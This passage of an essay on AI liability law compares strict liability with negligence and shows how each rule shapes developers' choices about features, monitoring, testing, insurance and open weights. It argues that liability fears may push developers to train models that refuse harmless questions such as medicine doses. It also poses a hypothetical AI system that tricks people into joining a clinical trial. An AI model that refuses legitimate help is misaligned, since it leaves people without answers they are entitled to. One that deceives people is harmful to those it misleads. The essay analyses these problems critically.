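Developers who expect to pay for injuries may add a safeguard, but they may also withdraw a useful feature, stop looking for problems or rewrite their terms of use. The liability rule affects which of these responses is cheapest, and a rule that compensates victims well can still give a company bad incentives.

### Care levels and activity levels

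Economists who study accidents distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. In the heating case, the developer takes more care by making the agent ask before it cuts the heating. The developer's level of activity depends on whether it sells the agent and how many buildings the agent manages.

Negligence law mostly controls how carefully people act. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is nicer. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability, he would have to compensate anyone he hit, so he would take the detour only if the view was worth more to him than the added risk to others.

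This argument for strict liability is weaker when an activity also benefits other people. Suppose a developer earns $200,000 a year from a voice-cloning feature. Patients who are losing their speech use it to keep their own voices, but scammers use it to impersonate people's relatives, causing $300,000 of harm a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The feature is worth having if its total benefit to everyone, including the developer's $200,000, is greater than that harm.

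- Total benefit of $1,000,000: the feature does $700,000 more good than harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $100,000 a year, so it withdraws a worthwhile feature. Under negligence, it pays nothing and keeps the feature.
- Total benefit of $250,000: the feature does $50,000 more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer withdraws it, which is the right result. Under negligence, the developer still earns $200,000, so it keeps a harmful feature.

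Strict liability gives the wrong result in the first case because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only a fifth of the benefit. Negligence gives the wrong result in the second because the developer pays for none of the harm.

Neither mistake is inevitable. In the first case, the developer might raise its prices enough to cover the $100,000, if the patients can afford it and most of the benefit goes to them rather than to people who never pay, such as users of a free version. In the second case, a court might decide that offering the feature at all was negligent. Whether courts would do that is one of the main disagreements between Ramakrishnan and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who defends strict liability.

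### Should developers pay for every misuse?

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. In a second example, a model makes it much easier to send bulk emails, which helps a criminal spread malware to more computers. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay in both cases, even though the developer did nothing wrong and most users of these features are honest.

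Medicine doses are a harder example, because the same answer can help one person and harm another. Most users who ask a model how much of a common medicine is safe want to avoid an overdose, but a few want to take one. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it has good reason to train the model to refuse far more often than is good for the public. A parent with a feverish child may benefit a great deal from the answer, but the developer earns almost nothing from giving it. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if providing the information was unreasonable.

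Anthropic seems to recognise this danger. Its published principles for Claude, which Ramakrishnan quotes, contrast frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Strict liability could also affect which markets a developer enters. More people in crisis will use a consumer chatbot than office software, so the developer might choose business customers even if both markets were equally profitable.

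In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that AI developers create risks for others without bearing the cost, much as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Weil would make developers pay for the harm they cause and would reward any benefits to outsiders separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes.

With perfect information, this would solve both voice-cloning cases. The government would pay the developer for the benefits that go to other people, which are $800,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second. After paying for the harm, the developer would be $700,000 ahead in the first case and $50,000 behind in the second, so it would keep only the worthwhile feature.

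But the government would have to measure the benefits of each feature. Ramakrishnan points out that even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by training its model to refuse the question about doses. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward the developer when its model answers particular kinds of question, and no legislature is likely to write one in that much detail. Ramakrishnan seems right, at least for ordinary misuse.

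*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that negligence law overlooks some of the choices that create risk. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, by asking whether they used well-established safety techniques. A company that meets that standard has little reason to invent better techniques, but having to pay for every injury would give it one. Weil also notes that users can leave a chatbot that harms them, but injured strangers have no such influence over the developer.

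Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do ask whether someone should have undertaken an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Social norms excuse a scenic drive but not the release of a model that might steal from strangers. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, a defence that would invite punitive damages.

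Even so, juries may decide such questions badly. In the voice-cloning example, unless the judge had already dismissed the claim, the jury would have to decide whether the total benefit was $250,000 or $350,000.

One compromise is to limit strict liability to unusually dangerous AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model bill that compares frontier development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar comparison. But courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use explosives rather than those who sell them. Ramakrishnan adds that it is hard to say which capabilities should count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably would count, but one that can find flaws in complicated software might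 also be valuable to people defending the grid. A court would have to weigh risks against benefits to draw the line, as it already does in negligence cases.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, instead asks what risk remains after a company has taken care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Strict liability would be unsuitable for AI financial advice because a market crash hurts everyone at once and the adviser cannot control it. By this test, a heating agent that occasionally injures a tenant seems well suited to strict liability, since the injuries are scattered and a company can insure against them. A model that helps someone start a pandemic is a harder case, although campaigners for strict liability worry most about disasters of that kind.

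Weil and Ramakrishnan may also disagree less about everyday misuse than their general arguments suggest. Weil helped design the 2025 version of Rhode Island's liability bill, which left existing law to govern harm that the user intended.

### The advantage of not knowing

Monitoring users' conversations can make a company safer, but it can also expose the company to liability as an accomplice. An accomplice must at least know about the wrong, and a company that reads its users' conversations is more likely to know.

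Suppose two companies each have ten users who are planning attacks. The first company's reviewers read suspicious conversations and prevent eight attacks. In the other two cases, a reviewer understands the plan but a manager decides to leave the account open. The second company never reviews conversations, and all ten attacks go ahead. If liability depended only on knowledge, the first company could be liable for two attacks and the second for none. Negligence law partly corrects this, because victims of all ten attacks could argue that the second company should have monitored its users. The doctrine of wilful blindness helps less, because it applies only to a company that already suspects something specific.

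The Tumbler Ridge suits show how a company's monitoring can become evidence against it. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province sued in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about messages staff had flagged. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies this. If nobody at OpenAI had looked at the messages, there would have been no recommendation to reject, but OpenAI would also have had no reason to ban the attacker's first account.

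Testing creates a similar problem because, as Ramakrishnan explains, a company's tests can help a plaintiff prove that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Manufacturers of toxic substances have long had this reason to avoid testing them. Regulators can make manufacturers of drugs, cars and chemicals investigate and report dangers, but AI developers face much lighter requirements.

Disclosure can also create legal risk for a developer. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also use warnings from whistleblowers and other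 insiders to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Another developer might conclude that it should put less in writing.

Avoiding testing and documentation would not always be wise for a developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how a company manages risk can improve safety and reduce costs. American courts judge companies by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may carry legal weight, and a company could show a jury that it followed one. In its answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI similarly says that GPT-4o passed "thorough testing" that covered users' mental health. But a company must decide whether to run a test before it knows whether the results will help its defense or the plaintiff's case.

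Strict liability would not remove this incentive. The plaintiff would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence that the model caused the injury would become even more valuable because she would have little else to prove. Evidence that the company knew about the danger could still lead to punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that a legislature could make:

- A developer that injures somebody would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or at least made a reasonable effort to do so.
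- It would also pay extra if it had not regularly employed independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for this failure.
- After a catastrophe, a developer could face penalties for omitting a safety precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm.

The last proposal might help good precautions spread, but it would also give companies a reason to agree quietly not to adopt expensive ones. All these penalties would come too late to prevent the first injury. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks in advance and should give independent inspectors the power to check.

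### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages does less to deter it from taking risks that could bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, choosing between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The table adds the expected losses, which are the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost.

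| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic programme. The cost of the programme plus the developer's own expected loss comes to $60 million for the basic programme, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

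Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to take care, because a careful developer may owe nothing. This is true of the advanced programme if a court would accept it as reasonable care, since the developer could then spend $50 million and escape liability, which is cheaper than $60 million. But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive programme, and the developer would rather risk bankruptcy than pay $200 million. On these figures, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court sets the standard of care too low.

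After a disaster, a developer that expects lawsuits to bankrupt it may also gamble on a risky new model, because it has little left to lose if that model causes another disaster. Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of liability can adequately deter harms of this size.

Weil's solution is to punish near misses. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages would be $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would therefore pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

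Courts would be reluctant to do this. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and $20 million is 200 times each participant's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards with a ratio above single digits would satisfy due process. Jurors would also struggle to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% risk, a difference that would change the award tenfold. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and must do so before anything has gone wrong.

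Weil accepts that companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The award should therefore depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A company might also try to hide a near miss, and it would have much more reason to do so if it faced damages of $2 billion rather than $10 million.

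Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover the risk on its own could not release its model. This would make either the insurer or the developer consider the cost of a disaster in advance, although insurers, like developers, can go bankrupt.

### Labels, logs and open weights

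If developers are held liable more readily for malfunctions than for misuse, they benefit when a court calls an event misuse. The cheapest way to prepare a misuse argument is through the terms of use. For example, a developer could forbid users to rely on its chatbot for medical advice while training the chatbot to answer medical questions. The developer would lose few customers as long as it never enforced the prohibition.

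Developers have the opposite incentive when making promises about the model, because the "perfection tax" in Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) falls on those that set safety goals. Together, the two incentives encourage developers to write many rules for users and few for models. Courts can weaken both incentives by considering how the company actually trained and marketed the system.

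Developers can also try to shift liability to other businesses. The Future of Life Institute says frontier companies use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. If the deployer in the heating case had agreed to cover the developer's losses, it might have to pay for a flaw in a model it could not retrain. The developer would then have less reason to fix the flaw.

Chat logs are useful to both sides in a lawsuit. OpenAI has relied on Adam Raine's conversations to argue that he evaded its safeguards, but *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not give British Columbia the attacker's conversations. Unless courts could infer that missing records were unfavorable to the company (an adverse inference), a company would have reason to keep only the records that help its case.

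A developer that releases its weights openly may have no logs. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used a particular model if its weights are open than if the developer hosts it. Suppose hosting a model would lead to $10 million of expected harm, 90% of which victims could trace to the developer, while releasing the weights would lead to $30 million, of which they could trace only 20%. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $9 million if it hosted the model and $6 million if it released the weights, so the more dangerous choice would be cheaper.

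Negligence could reverse this if a court would consider hosting reasonable and open release careless. The developer would then owe nothing for hosting and still expect to pay $6 million for open release. But open release can also be reasonable, for example because it allows outside researchers to study the model. In that case, negligence would give the developer no reason to prefer one option over the other.

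### What companies have changed so far

The clearest change so far is in when OpenAI reports users to the police. In late February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government it had changed its rules for referring violent users "over the past several months". BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the company worked with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts on the new criteria. The Logic quotes OpenAI as saying it would now report the account it had banned in June 2025.

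OpenAI announced the changes in February, before seven families sued over the shooting in April and British Columbia sued in September, so those suits cannot have caused them. The Raine family's suit of August 2025 and a general fear of being sued could have influenced the changes. But OpenAI also faced strong political pressure, since Canada's justice minister had threatened new legislation unless the company acted quickly.

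That pressure continued in March, when Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports the request. A spokesperson told BetaKit that OpenAI was strengthening its criteria, but did not confirm that it would apply them to old messages. At least in public, OpenAI responded to criticism of what it knew by promising to report more, not by monitoring less. That is a better response than the incentive not to know would suggest, but a company that fears blame only for staying silent may report too many innocent users.

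Age checks also followed lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued, and began estimating users' ages more widely in January 2026. Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia sued. Her complaint had criticised the lack of an age check, so the suit probably contributed to the change. But the Federal Trade Commission had also started questioning both companies in September 2025, and California had passed its law on companion chatbots in October. The lawsuits have continued, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the October 2026 state suits accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users are children.

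There is less evidence that liability explains the new limits on access to hacking capabilities. Ramakrishnan describes an OpenAI programme from February 2026 in which people can verify their identity to use models for high-risk security work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it had a less capable model answer some sensitive questions. Both measures avoid refusing everybody, and a court might well count them as reasonable precautions. But the companies had other reasons to prevent serious cyberattacks, and no lawsuit seems to have prompted either measure.

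Insurers have been more cautious. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. One worry is that a flaw in a widely used model could injure thousands of people at once, which would make the claims much harder to spread than those from ordinary accidents. The lawsuits against chatbot companies may have added to that worry, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the exclusions.

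An insurance exclusion gives the deployer in the heating case more reason to set a minimum temperature, because the deployer would have to pay for an injury itself. It also makes the deployer more likely to be unable to pay the tenant's $200,000. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) suggest in *Untangling AI Liability* that the availability of insurance will influence how much liability it is reasonable to impose. Widespread exclusions would have a harsher effect under Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance, because a developer that could not cover the risk itself would have to keep its model off the market.
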